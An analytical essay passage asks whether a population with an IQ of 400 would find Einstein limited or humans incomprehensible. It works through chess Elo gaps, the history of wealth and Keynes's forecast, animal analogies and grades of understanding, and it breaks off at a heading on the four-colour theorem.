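Alexander considered several explanations. The brain might play chess in a very roundabout way, like a girl who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks because her powerful computer runs only Minecraft. Machines might be far better than us at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their overall performance happens to fall within the human range. Or the human range might really be wide. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50,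 an average person 100 and Einstein 200.

Alexander looked for a real measure of this kind and tried the encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is smaller than the gap between mice and chimpanzees if measured as a ratio (3 against 5), but larger if measured as a difference (5 against 2). The same scores can therefore support Yudkowsky's diagram or the opposite one. Alexander leaned towards a wide human range but found it shocking, and his main objection was a feeling that it couldn't possibly be true.

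Grace (2015) had already proposed, in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, an explanation that makes the width of the range much less informative. Grace describes a yard full of rocket cars that look the same but have very different top speeds, from several hundred miles an hour to barely a crawl. The slow cars have broken parts, such as a faulty fuel tank, and an afternoon's repair could make one of them fast. Designing a fast car from nothing could take two centuries. Someone building a car from scratch could therefore be wrong to conclude from the cars in the yard that, once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best.

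In the same way, the smartest people may be better copies of a design that everyone shares. New harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would vary in intelligence even if the design were hard to improve. Grace points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet nobody thinks that a machine at the level of a dead human is about to overtake the living. Alexander accepted that mutations might explain why people differ, but he still found it mysterious that the differences should look so large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person.

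More recent AI systems have crossed a good part of the human range much faster than chess programs did, as the two-year rise in their scores on Maxim Lott's IQ test suggests. The time this takes evidently depends heavily on the machines' methods and funding, so it is a poor measure of the range's width.

The idea of broken parts is more useful to the thought experiment than the rest of this dispute. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, Einstein had an ordinary human brain with unusually few faults, and nobody has ever seen a brain with none. *SRG 4*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, lists genetic "spell-checking" as one possible way to produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. The gap would be large even without a new brain design, though not necessarily as large as an IQ of 400 suggests.

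### An 800-point gap in chess

Chess players have a scale that measures how far apart they are. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on results. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0.

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of half a point. If A is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and A's expected score is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If A is 800 points behind, the exponent is 2 and A's expected score is 1/101, or about 1 percent, which is roughly one win or two draws in a hundred games. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against A by ten, so A's expected score shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

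The Effective Altruism Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts the chess program AlphaZero's Elo rating at about 3500. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, so the Elo formula predicts that he would score a little under 3 percent of the points against it. This is approximate because programs mostly earn their ratings against other programs. AlphaZero did not play perfectly, and lost 24 of 1,200 games against the program Stockfish. So even after people had studied chess for centuries, the best human players were well below a program that could itself be improved on. The post also values a pawn at about 200 points, so a three-pawn head start might be enough to give Carlsen an even match.

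The large gap in chess shows that people can devote their lives to a kind of thinking, produce champions who seem astonishing, and still leave most of the possible improvement for someone else to make. It doesn't show that the gap in physics is equally large, because chess has fixed rules and quick results, and much of the thinking that people admire in Einstein has neither.

Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is about a player who cannot see a gap of this kind. Mr. Humman, a member of a small-town chess club, gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master rated 2400, which by the formula amounts to claiming a rating of 2330. He loses and blames luck, because he had no way of foreseeing the capture that decided the game. He grants his opponent only an advantage in speed, since the Master played three games at once and edited an essay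 between moves. Humman saw no rule or idea that he didn't already know, so he cannot imagine how the Master's moves could be better than his own. He even offers to become the Master's partner and make up for the Master's weaknesses.

The Master has already told Humman that he builds positions that look strong now but doesn't try to picture the board five or fifteen moves later. Tessa, a young woman who argues with Humman in the grocery, explains that the better player would probably choose a somewhat better move in most positions. These small advantages add up, so he can win nearly every game without making any miraculous moves.

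People who imagine a mind far above Einstein's tend to imagine Einstein thinking faster, because speed is the easiest improvement for a less capable mind to see. Being unable to picture better judgment or longer foresight is weak evidence that they are impossible. Humman couldn't picture them either, even while losing to an opponent who had them.

Humman also objects that intelligence is not a single line, and Tessa asks whether he is therefore no smarter than a squirrel. He replies that language and abstract thought put all humans in the highest possible tier. Chess suggests that people who have crossed the same threshold can still differ greatly in ability. Everyone who knows the rules has crossed a threshold that no squirrel will cross, yet players' ratings differ by more than 2,000 points. A similar threshold for thought in general might affect whether we could learn the population's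 ideas, but it would not stop the population from outclassing us.

The story favors Yudkowsky's side. Several readers complained that Humman is a caricature. Everyone else in the story knows from the ratings that the Master is better, but nobody has measured a mind with an IQ of 400. The story is a good reply to people who are sure that nothing could be far smarter than us, but it doesn't provide evidence that something could be.

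### What would look limited and what would not

To the imagined population, the most obvious human limits would be how little we can hold in mind, how few options we consider, how short our arguments are and how often we make mistakes. Frequent mistakes make long arguments unreliable. If a thinker has a 1 percent chance of a slip at each step, the chance of avoiding one falls below half after 69 steps and to about 37 percent after 100 (0.99^100). For a thinker who slips once in 10,000 steps, it falls below half only after more than 6,900. Humans get around this by writing things down and asking other people to check them, which works but is slow.

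Einstein's greatest work, general relativity, is an example. He began trying to extend relativity to gravity in 1907, published wrong equations in 1913, and defended them for about two years before he reached the right ones in November 1915. The population might wonder why this took eight years and why he kept the wrong equations for so long. Yudkowsky notes on Read the Sequences that if an important insight takes five minutes, a thinker who is awake 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 a month.

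None of this is evidence against Einstein's equations of 1915. They correctly predict the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight, and any deeper theory would have to agree with them wherever tests have confirmed them. The population might know a shorter or more general theory, just as it might know a shorter or more general proof than Euclid's that there are infinitely many primes. The human result would then be less interesting but just as true.

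Premise 2 is therefore right about how humans reason but mostly wrong about their best results. The population might still admire the reasoning, as a strong chess player can be impressed by a child's play without seeing the child as a rival. Yudkowsky says Einstein deserves applause for doing physics with a brain that evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, which he likens to building "the fastest car ever to be made entirely out of Jello".

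We can partly test premise 2 against history, because today's readers of old books score higher on IQ tests than the writers' contemporaries would have. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2017 that the smartest thinkers of the 17th, 18th and 19th centuries seem to him about as smart as those of the 20th. He says the same of the ancient Greeks, and asks which recent thinkers clearly exceed Plato, Aristotle, Descartes, Hume, Kant or Gauss.

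Caplan adds that the comparison favours modern thinkers in three ways. There are more people to choose from, recent thinkers inherited the knowledge of earlier ones, and women in earlier centuries had little chance to show what they could do. He thinks that after correcting for these advantages, one might well conclude that the best minds since 1900 are inferior to their predecessors. At the least, Hume still doesn't look mediocre after a century of rising test scores.

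His readers gave reasons to be careful. Abe asked which substantial writing by Gauss Caplan had read, and which work by a great recent mathematician he had compared it with. Andrew_FL pointed out that an average can rise while the top stays the same. Life expectancy grew by decades over the 20th century, but the remaining life expectancy of people who had already reached 90 changed much less. If the top of the intelligence range hasn't risen either, the best readers of Hume today are no smarter than his best readers in 1750. Caplan would then be comparing equals, which could not show how human reasoning looks to someone far smarter.

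Old reasoning can look limited to people who merely know more. When a reader called Brian read famous philosophers in high school, he was surprised at how easily he could spot faulty assumptions and errors of logic in the older ones, while the 20th-century ones often confused him. He took this to mean that recent thinkers are smarter. But he probably wasn't a better philosopher at seventeen than Descartes. He had grown up among people who had absorbed several centuries of objections to Descartes, some of which had become common sense. In the same way, the population would find some of our thinking limited because of its education rather than its IQ.

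### One mind compared with a population

A single person with an IQ of 400 born among us would learn from human textbooks and then do most of the advanced thinking alone. A comment on *SRG 4* considers a milder case, a person three standard deviations above von Neumann. Such a person could perhaps master any one field better than any human, but not all of them, because there is too much to learn and remember. A population can divide the fields among specialists. Its members would also make up words for their own ideas and be able to find one another's mistakes, and we could not do either for a lone genius.

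The population would also benefit from cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge over many generations. Early farmers took about 3,500 years to get from stone pits to raised grain stores, and there is no sign that this depended on one exceptional mind. Groups can also lose knowledge. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a mathematical model to argue that the people of Tasmania lost skills such as making bone tools because, after rising seas cut them off from Australia, they were too few for the best learners of each generation to keep up with the best of the one before. Other researchers dispute his account of Tasmania. But if he is even partly right, a group's abilities depend on how many people its members can learn from as well as on how clever they are.

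*Superintelligence 5*, another set of notes from the reading group, summarises Bostrom's three ways to exceed human intelligence. A mind may think faster, consist of many smaller minds working together, or do things that humans in practice cannot do at all. The imagined population would exceed human intelligence in at least the second way and probably the third. According to the notes, adding people is for some tasks a poor substitute for improving them. One person who thinks ten times faster will find a fact ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching separately will find it only a bit sooner than one.

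Science may be one of those tasks. In a comment on the same notes, Phil Goetz reported a count of scientific and technical progress based on four lists of important advances. Between 1800 and 2000, the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen about as much, so the total had hardly changed. He attributes this to limited attention, since researchers can read only so many papers and most results go unnoticed.

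Others in the discussion thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but a few years later a publishable result required stacking several sheets with extreme precision. Goetz's figures also seem to imply that discoveries would continue at the present rate if we cut science back to its size in the 1700s, and he doubted this.

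If Goetz is right, a population that could read and remember far more than we can would remove the main bottleneck and make discoveries much faster than we would expect from its size. If the graphene researcher is right, the population would soon run out of problems that are easy for it and slow down too, though at a much more advanced stage. Either way, multiplying one person's ability by the size of the population would not give a good estimate of what it could do.

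Intelligence also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Live Science's *What If Humans Were Twice as Intelligent?* asked two intelligence researchers about a society with an average IQ of 200. The neuroscientist Richard Haier expected it to solve some problems that we can't, perhaps including cheap desalination, just as 100 engineers are more likely to make a breakthrough than 10. But he thought its people would have exactly the same range of personalities as we do, so it would not necessarily be a better society. The psychologist Earl Hunt speculated that petty crime would fall while corporate fraud became more sophisticated. He thought regulators would be smarter too, and didn't know which side would win.

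These are informal opinions about a much smaller increase, but Hunt's example applies just as well at an IQ of 400. When people use their intelligence against each other, much of the gain cancels out. A tournament among players rated 3500 has as many losers as winners, and a society whose fraudsters and inspectors all have an IQ of 400 might have about as much fraud as ours. Its politics would probably impress us less than its individual members would.

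A population of machines could share knowledge more easily than a population of people. AI Impacts' excerpt from Bostrom describes a billion copies of one program that regularly combine their records, so that each copy has whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Brains cannot do this easily because each one stores its concepts in its own way, so even very intelligent people would have to explain things to each other in words. The copies would save that time, but they would tend to share blind spots. A billion of them might be worse at catching an error than a few people who had learned the subject in different ways.

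How limited Einstein looked would also depend on how long the population had existed. To show how much a superintelligence could work out from very little evidence, Yudkowsky once wrote about a civilisation with thousands of Einsteins who think for decades. He chose a civilisation because he expected readers to picture a single mind in a box as knowing only what someone had told it. The first generation of people with an IQ of 400 would be between these two cases, and would learn relativity from human teachers and schoolbooks. After a thousand years, their own discoveries would fill the books, and children might learn relativity in an afternoon, with little interest in who discovered it, as ours learn Archimedes' law of the lever.

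## The comparison with past wealth

Premise 3 of the argument compares human brilliance with the riches of the past. People who make this comparison often treat two claims as one. The first is that the great fortunes of earlier centuries seem modest to us. The second is that people in those centuries could not have imagined the wealth we have.

The first claim is meant to support premise 2, that the smartest humans would look limited to the imagined population. The second claim seems to favour the stronger conclusion that we could not understand such a population at all.

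### How past fortunes look today

In 1580 Francis Drake came home to England with a shipload of treasure stolen from Spain. Queen Elizabeth, a major shareholder in the voyage, used her share to pay off England's entire foreign debt and balance her budget, and she still had about £40,000 to invest. John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, calculated that £40,000 growing at 3¼ percent a year since then would have roughly equalled all of Britain's foreign investments in his day, about £4 billion. Today £40,000 is about a year's pay for a full-time worker in Britain.

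Most of that contrast is inflation, so it proves little. A fairer comparison uses inflation-adjusted GDP per head, the value of everything an economy produces in a year divided by its population. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which describes the standard historical series, the world average rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, so the average person had 13.7 times as much income in 2020 as in 1820.

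Earlier growth was much slower. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that British GDP per head grew by 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and by 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870. At those rates, income per head slightly more than doubled over the first six centuries and again over the next 170 years.

These figures are less exact than they look. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* warns that no official statistics fully cover GDP before 1900. The economic historians Bolt and van Zanden, who work on the Maddison series, grade the data for each region from 1 (high quality) to 4 (low quality). For 1820, they give three of the eight regions a 3 and the other five a 4. The true increase could well be 10 or 20 times instead of 13.7, but no plausible error would change the conclusion that people today are much richer.

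Averages don't describe great fortunes, for which the usual example is the banker Nathan Rothschild. He died in Frankfurt on 28 July 1836, aged 58 (Drucker 2023, *Nathan Mayer Rothschild*). The Reason Foundation's *Nothing to sneeze at* gives the cause as an infection, probably from a boil, and cites the historian David Landes's view that Rothschild was probably the richest man in the world. Antibiotics from an ordinary pharmacy would probably have cured him. The same commentary cites the death of President Coolidge's son in 1924, after a blister from playing tennis at the White House became infected. Penicillin came into general use about twenty years later.

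Rothschild's fortune still looks enormous as a share of the world's wealth. Treasury Today's *Nathan Rothschild*, an undated trade article, claims that no individual now owns as large a share as he did, though this may no longer be true because the largest fortunes have grown quickly in recent years. A large share of the world's wealth buys some things that economic growth does not make cheap, such as other people's time, the best land in a capital city and the attention of governments. Rothschild had far more of these than a modern worker does, although the worker has better medical care.

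Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we satisfy only by being above our fellows. Rothschild's money failed to meet an absolute need that a modern worker can meet easily, but it met relative needs as well as any fortune today. The value of human brilliance could also be partly relative and partly absolute. Einstein's rank was relative, but his theory of gravity also met a need that had nothing to do with rank.

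The example of Rothschild also shows a gap between premise 3, which is about what people can buy, and premise 2, which it is meant to support and which is about how people reason. His money now looks limited because it couldn't buy penicillin, but nobody thinks he was a worse banker for that. His firm was the biggest bank in the world for most of the century after 1815, and his judgment about bonds is still as impressive. Someone could accept that all past fortunes have come to look small and still doubt that the best past reasoning will come to look small too.

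### What people in the past failed to imagine

In the mid-1990s the economist William Nordhaus burned 9 kilograms of wood, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the light from each with a light meter. He wanted to know what light had cost at different times, whatever people used to produce it. Tim Harford explains the results in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood gave as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By the early 1990s, the pay for sixty hours of work bought 52 years of light from such a bulb, about 500,000 times as much.

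Our World in Data's *Light at Night* reports a 16,000-fold fall in the price of light in the United Kingdom. A million lumen-hours, roughly the light of one candle burning for nine years, cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both in 2000 prices. The fall is smaller than Harford's figure partly because it starts in the Middle Ages instead of with wood fires, and partly because it adjusts for inflation but not for the rise in hourly earnings.

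People used far more light as its price fell. Fouquet and Pearson (2006) found in *Seven centuries of energy services* that by 2000 light in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth of its price in 1800, while each person used 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person therefore at most roughly doubled, while income per person rose fifteenfold.

Nobody in 1800 could have guessed the figure of 6,500, but it would not have baffled anyone, because more light is a larger amount of something people already had. They had seen daylight, which is much brighter than any lamp, and they knew that palaces burned thousands of candles for a ball. An economist of the time would have doubted that ordinary families would one day light their homes more brightly than a palace, but would have known exactly what the claim meant.

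New kinds of goods were much harder to imagine than more of the same goods. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, discuss a test that separates the two. Suppose you have $1,000 to spend from either the 1893 or the 1993 Sears, Roebuck catalogue. By official price statistics, a dollar bought more than ten times as much in 1893, so if modern wealth were just more of the same goods, everyone should choose the old catalogue.

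They expect most people to want both. The first two or three hundred dollars would go on bargains at the prices of 1893, when work trousers cost $2.29 and, outside the catalogue, a pound of steak cost 50 cents. The last few hundred would go on video recorders, compact-disc players and other things that nobody in 1893 had "even imagined". People who fell ill would certainly choose a modern hospital. Bresnahan and Gordon guess that people would need only three, five or seven times as much money in 1993 to live as well as in 1893, instead of more than ten. Their guess isn't based on a survey, but the reasoning behind it is sound. New goods are worth a lot to people who know about them, and ordinary price statistics mostly leave that value out.

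Even new goods usually meet old needs. Bresnahan and Gordon note that one can see the radio as entirely new, or as a faster newspaper combined with a more versatile player piano and a cheap concert hall with poor sound. People had always wanted to travel, to hear music and to survive infections. Rothschild would easily have understood the idea of a medicine that cured his infection, and would have paid almost anything for it, but he could not have imagined that it would come from a mould.

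New goods also make it hard to say how much richer we are than people in the past. By official figures, American real wages rose by a factor of 13 between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus suspected that the price statistics had missed much of the value of new and improved goods. His cautious correction raised the factor to 40, and his bolder one raised it to 190. Charles Hulten, commenting on Nordhaus's paper, divided average disposable income in 1991, about $17,200, by each factor. In 1991 dollars, the average American of 1800 would have had $1,300 a year by the official figures, $430 by the cautious correction and $90 by the bold one. Nobody could live for a year on what $90 bought in 1991, so the bold correction must be wrong.

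Bresnahan and Gordon think one problem when comparing wealth across time is whose tastes we use. Cars are worth a great deal to people who live in suburbs, but those suburbs were built because people had cars. The suburbanites' grandparents could walk to the shops and meet their neighbours on the way, and did not feel deprived. A family of 1895 brought to the present might marvel at our inventions but still miss the dance hall, the player piano and burlesque. They would agree that we are richer, though perhaps not by as much as we think.

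The same problem would arise for the imagined population. It would judge human thinking by the questions it cares about, which might be ones we have never asked. If Einstein visited the population, he might admire its physics but be disappointed that nobody there was interested in the problems he had hoped to see solved. Even if both sides agreed about which was more intelligent, they could disagree about how much had been gained.

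### Keynes's forecast for his grandchildren

Keynes published his essay during the Depression, when many people thought economic progress was over. He tried to predict what life would be like a hundred years later, in 2030. His forecast is a good test of what someone can foresee, because he was very able, he made numerical predictions, and 2030 is almost here.

Keynes thought the ordinary person's standard of living had hardly changed from about 2000 BCE to 1700 CE, with the best periods at most twice as good as the worst. Since then it had risen about fourfold in Europe and the United States. He attributed the rise to the accumulation of capital and a stream of technical inventions, and expected both to continue. If capital grew by 2 percent a year, it would be about seven and a half times as large in a century. Technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 percent a year.

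From this he predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high in 2030 as in 1930. That requires growth of between 1.4 and 2.1 percent a year. The Maddison Project's figures put British GDP per head in 2010 at about 4.4 times its 1930 level. British incomes have grown slowly since then, so the country will probably finish within his range, near the bottom.

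Keynes expected the struggle for subsistence to be over, or nearly over, within a hundred years if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. The largest war in history began nine years after he wrote, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since then. Income per head grew about as he predicted despite both, which makes his success more striking.

His best-known prediction was that once people had enough money, they would prefer leisure to more goods and would share out the remaining work in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". This was reasonable at the time, since working hours had been falling for a century. But a full-time week in Britain is still more than twice as long as he predicted, and Crafts (2022), in *The 15-Hour Week*, concludes that the prediction will not come true.

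Crafts also found that Keynes was too pessimistic about leisure over a whole lifetime. The hours a person in the United Kingdom could expect to have for leisure and home production rose by 58 percent between 1931 and 2011. People took much of the extra time as retirement, because they lived longer. They have to save for those years, which also helps to explain the length of the working week. Crafts estimated that a man of 20 could expect to work about 114,000 hours over the rest of his life in 1881, but only about 71,000 in 2011.

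Other economists explain the long week differently. Becker and Rayo (2008) make the argument stated in their title, *Why Keynes underestimated consumption and overestimated leisure for the long run*. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points out that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and argues that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. Keynes's own essay offers another possible explanation, that relative needs may be insatiable because they rise with the general level, but he did not expect them to keep most people at work. He also predicted that people would come to regard the love of money as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity". This prediction is harder to check, but there is little sign of it so far.

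Keynes could forecast how rich people would be without knowing what would make them rich. He needed only a growth rate and some reason to think it would last. To help readers picture the result, he pointed to "houses, transport, and the like", which meant more of what people already had. The essay doesn't mention antibiotics or computers, and he could not have described them in any detail. But how people spend their time and money depends heavily on what they can buy and how long they live. He predicted the size of modern wealth well but not how people would use it, because only predicting its use required knowing about things nobody had yet invented.

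We should expect the same of guesses about a population with an IQ of 400. It may be reasonable to say that such a population would make discoveries faster than we do, or solve problems that have defeated us for centuries. It is much less reasonable to say which problems it would choose or what it would do with the answers. (Whether anyone can forecast the behaviour of smarter minds in more detail is a separate question.)

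One good forecast is not much of a track record. Keynes's range of four to eight was wide, and he was predicting that a two-century trend would last another century. Fouquet and Pearson warn against relying too heavily on past trends even for something as well documented as the use of light.

### What the comparison establishes

Suppose someone in 1700 had all the figures that economic historians have since reconstructed, and used them to estimate the highest standard of living a society could reach. On Keynes's account, the figures would cover four thousand years in which the best periods were at most twice as good as the worst. A careful person might have allowed for a society two or three times as rich as any before it, and thought this generous. The estimate would have been far too low, because the figures showed only what people had managed with the tools and knowledge they had.

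The strongest lesson of the wealth comparison is that the best case anyone has seen is poor evidence of the best possible case, especially when every known case was subject to the same limits. Every mind in the historical record ran on a human brain, with its slow neurons and small working memory. The history of wealth is therefore a good reply to anyone who says that nothing could be much more intelligent than Einstein because nobody ever has been.

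The comparison answers only that argument, and doesn't show that a much higher level is possible in any other case. Sometimes the best that anyone has seen is also the best possible. Ancient Greek mathematicians knew of five regular convex solids, including the cube, and after more than two thousand years of further mathematics we still have five, because there cannot be a sixth.

Euclid's *Elements* ends with a proof that there are only five regular solids, so the Greeks did not have to infer this from their failure to find a sixth. Someone who thinks human intelligence is close to a ceiling needs a similar argument about what limits thinking in general. The suggestion that human reasoning is already close to the best possible is an attempt to supply one. The wealth comparison does not answer that suggestion and only rebuts a bad argument for the same conclusion.

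Hindsight also makes the comparison look better than it is. We picked wealth as the example because we know it grew. Bolt and van Zanden report that, according to recent research, GDP per head in China fell by about a third in the 18th century and hardly changed in the 19th. A Chinese scholar in 1900 would have seen that people two hundred years earlier were richer than his contemporaries. If he had invented the thought experiment, he might have used wealth as an example of decline.

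Growth also may not continue where it has been fast. Nordhaus suggested in 1982 that the world might be running out of new ideas as Texas was running out of oil. Bresnahan and Gordon took this possibility seriously. The most important inventions, such as cars, electric light and antibiotics, had spread when American productivity was growing fastest, roughly from 1920 to 1965, and they thought later innovations more often repackaged what people already had. Developments in the computer industry since 1996 are a reason to revisit that judgment. But the rise of modern wealth is a single episode of about two centuries, and we don't know how typical it is.

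### Where the comparison breaks down

Money has a true zero, which is the same in every currency, so it makes sense to say that one fortune is ten times another. IQ has no true zero, so its ratios are meaningless. Saying that the population would be to Einstein as a modern billionaire is to a medieval duke therefore applies a ratio of wealth to a scale that doesn't support ratios. Even ratios of wealth become unreliable when the two sides own different kinds of things, as Nordhaus's range of 13 to 190 shows.

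A bigger difference is that the people who created modern wealth had much the same brains as their ancestors. Two hundred years is about eight generations, which is too short for evolution to have changed the human brain much. Test scores have risen, but not because people are now born with a different kind of brain. We are richer mainly because we have more knowledge, machines and trading partners, along with institutions that help us use them. The thought experiment is about a gap in ability, whereas the enormous gap in wealth appeared with hardly any change in natural ability.

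This matters most for the claim that people in the past could not have imagined what we have. If a merchant from 14th-century Florence were given a phone today, he would be frightened at first, and someone would have to tell him that there were no spirits in it. But he already sends letters to agents in Bruges and waits weeks for the replies, so he would see the use of a letter that arrives at once before anyone had finished explaining it. Within a few days he would be checking the price of wool, and within a month he would probably take the phone for granted.

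Learning to use a phone is much easier than learning how it works, which most phone owners don't know either. The merchant would need years of mathematics and physics to understand it, and at his age he might never finish. His children could learn it, since many engineers alive today grew up in homes without electricity and started from roughly the same point.

Ordinary people came to accept the germ theory of disease, an idea their grandparents had not imagined. In a chapter that Bresnahan and Gordon summarise, Joel Mokyr and Rebecca Stein argue that the theory explains much of the large fall in death rates in the four decades before the First World War. To benefit from it, households had to learn that invisible living things cause illness, and then change how they fed their babies, cooked and washed. Doctors took a long time to accept the theory, and it took longer to reach ordinary homes.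 But people in England bought more soap per head even though its price was rising, especially after 1900. Many of them had little schooling, and all of them had the same kind of brain as the people who had blamed disease on bad air.

An unimagined idea is therefore very different from an incomprehensible one. An idea is unimagined if nobody has thought of it yet, and incomprehensible to someone if that person could not understand it even after a patient explanation. Most people in 1700 had not imagined germ theory, but we now teach it to small children.

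People's failure to imagine new inventions has little to do with how clever they are, because describing an invention in full is nearly the same as discovering it. Anyone who could have described penicillin in full in 1836, including which mould to grow and how to extract the drug, would have more or less discovered it. The lack of such a description does not show that people in 1836 could not have understood penicillin. Similarly, we cannot say what ideas a much smarter population would have, but this does not show that we could not understand them.

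The conclusion might still be true, because some ideas might require concepts that a human brain cannot form, a possibility philosophers call cognitive closure. But the history of wealth cannot be evidence for the conclusion, since people did come to understand the inventions that made us rich. If anything, that history shows that people can come to understand ideas very different from anything they had imagined.

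### Rival analogies

People use several other comparisons to describe minds far more intelligent than ours. Each has a weaker and a stronger party, and it matters a lot whether the weaker one can catch up.

A novice and an expert have the same sort of brain but differ in training and, often, in talent. This comparison supports premise 2 better than the comparison with wealth does, because it is about reasoning. For example, a chess master sees at once how little of the board a beginner has considered. But the comparison doesn't support the claim that we could not understand a superior mind, since beginners regularly follow experts' explanations and learn from them.

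A child and an adult differ in the brain itself as well as in education. A typical four-year-old cannot learn calculus, however well an adult explains it, but fourteen years later the same person may find it easy. That children learn supports the view that we could understand the population, but they learn partly because their brains are still growing, and ours have stopped. It is hard to tell how much of the four-year-old's difficulty comes from an immature brain and how much from not yet knowing any algebra, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

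People who draw the stronger conclusion most often use the comparison between animals and humans. The futurist Anders Sandberg gave a careful version in the Extropy thread of 2015, which Lubkin quoted in his reply. Sandberg wrote that, to an animal, humans do arbitrary things. They make odd sounds and move objects about, and then food appears or another human acts as if they had read the first one's mind. Sometimes the point becomes clearer long afterwards, but usually the animal sees no link between what the human did and what happened. It also cannot understand many human concerns, such as why a person would be sad about a piece of paper with scribbles on it.

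Sandberg expected superintelligences to seem much the same to us. They would do things and things would happen, and we would sometimes see that they had met one of their goals. If they were descended from humans, we might recognise some of their drives, alongside others that were totally alien. He thought they would mostly be confusing and boring, "except when they decide to play with us".

Sandberg's view is more moderate than the usual version, in which we understand nothing. On his view, we might recognise some of what a superior mind wanted without understanding how it got it. We would be in about the same position as a dog that doesn't know how a tin opener works but knows that dinner comes next. Lubkin also thought that effects would matter most to us. In his view, people on the list used the word "superintelligence" for minds that might exploit what we cannot see, with rapid and extreme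 consequences for us, which set them apart from minds that were "merely weird".

No human has ever been able to explain the piece of paper to a dog, but a dog cannot ask what the scribbles mean, look up a word or come back the next day with a better question. Humans can do all of these things, and they can also write down an explanation too long to remember and work through it over several years. Language and writing may make no difference once the gap is large enough, but we can't learn that from an animal that has neither. Anyone who uses the comparison with dogs to prove that we could not understand the population is assuming that the population differs from us in the same way that we differ from dogs, which is the point in dispute.

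The thought experiment needs a weaker party that can read, write and ask questions, and a mind that is far more capable because its brain is better. None of these comparisons has both. Novices and medieval merchants can ask questions, but their brains are as good as those of the people who answer. Dogs live with people whose brains are much better than theirs, but they can't ask questions. Small children come closest, but the gap closes as they grow up.

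A defender of the wealth comparison may argue that it understates the gap, because it compares people who all have ordinary human brains. They went from tallow candles to 52 years of light for a week's pay, and from dying of boils to buying antibiotics at the pharmacy. If better knowledge and tools alone could do that in a couple of centuries, then a population that also had far better brains should get much further ahead of us than we are of Rothschild.

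This is quite a good argument about the size of the gap. Better brains would presumably add to what knowledge and tools can do, and would probably speed up the growth of both. The argument could fail if something other than thinking holds progress back. A new drug needs years of trials, and a particle collider takes a long time to build however clever its designers are. But it would be surprising if intelligence made no difference, so the defender is probably right that the population could outdo us by more than we outdo the past.

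The reply gives much less support to the claim that we could not understand such a population. People have learned to understand inventions their ancestors never imagined, but they had the same kind of brains as the inventors. We therefore can't infer from the history of wealth whether we could learn to understand a population with different brains. The gap might be too wide for any explanation to cross, but the defender would need other evidence for that.

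## What it means to understand another mind's thinking

People who claim we could not understand a population with an IQ of 400 rarely explain what they mean by "understand". A dog that knows dinner is coming understands something about its owner, and so does a colleague who could have written the owner's last research paper. There are several kinds of understanding between these two, and a person can have one without the next.

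### Five grades of understanding

Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corner squares off a chessboard, which leaves 62 squares. A mathematician tells her student that 31 dominoes can't cover them if each domino covers two neighbouring squares.

The weakest grade of understanding is knowing what the other mind wants. The student knows that the mathematician wants to settle whether the dominoes fit. A beginner playing a chess master likewise knows that the master wants to checkmate him, but knowing this helps the beginner very little.

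A stronger grade is knowing that the other mind's conclusion is true. If the mathematician is honest and reliable, the student now knows that the dominoes don't fit without knowing how the mathematician worked it out, which is how most people know most of their science.

Checking means establishing that each step of the reasoning is correct. Suppose the mathematician gives the student a printout of a computer's attempts to lay the dominoes in every possible way. With enough patience, the student could confirm that every attempt fails and that no case is missing. She would no longer depend on the mathematician's word, but she still wouldn't see why the dominoes don't fit.

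Grasping means seeing why the reasoning works, well enough to summarise it, vary it and use it elsewhere. The mathematician now points out that opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. The student can summarise this in a sentence, and she sees that removing any two squares of the same colour would also make the covering impossible. She may even use the idea to show that a knight, which lands on the opposite colour with every move, cannot visit all 25 squares of a five-by-five board once each and return to its starting square on the 25th move.

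In the strongest grade of understanding, a person could have found the reasoning herself. The student grasps the argument completely, but if she had met the puzzle on a plain white grid, she might have tried arrangements of dominoes for a year without thinking of colouring the squares.

The grades don't form a strict order. The student can grasp the argument without knowing why the mathematician cares about dominoes, and people sometimes think they grasp an argument that careful checking would show to be wrong. In 1877 the mathematician Georg Cantor wrote of one of his own results, "I see it, but I don't believe it." *Mechanical Mathematicians*, a set of lecture slides on computer proofs, also lists the opposite reaction, "I don't see it but I believe it", which is how many mathematicians feel about the four-colour theorem.

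### The four-colour theorem

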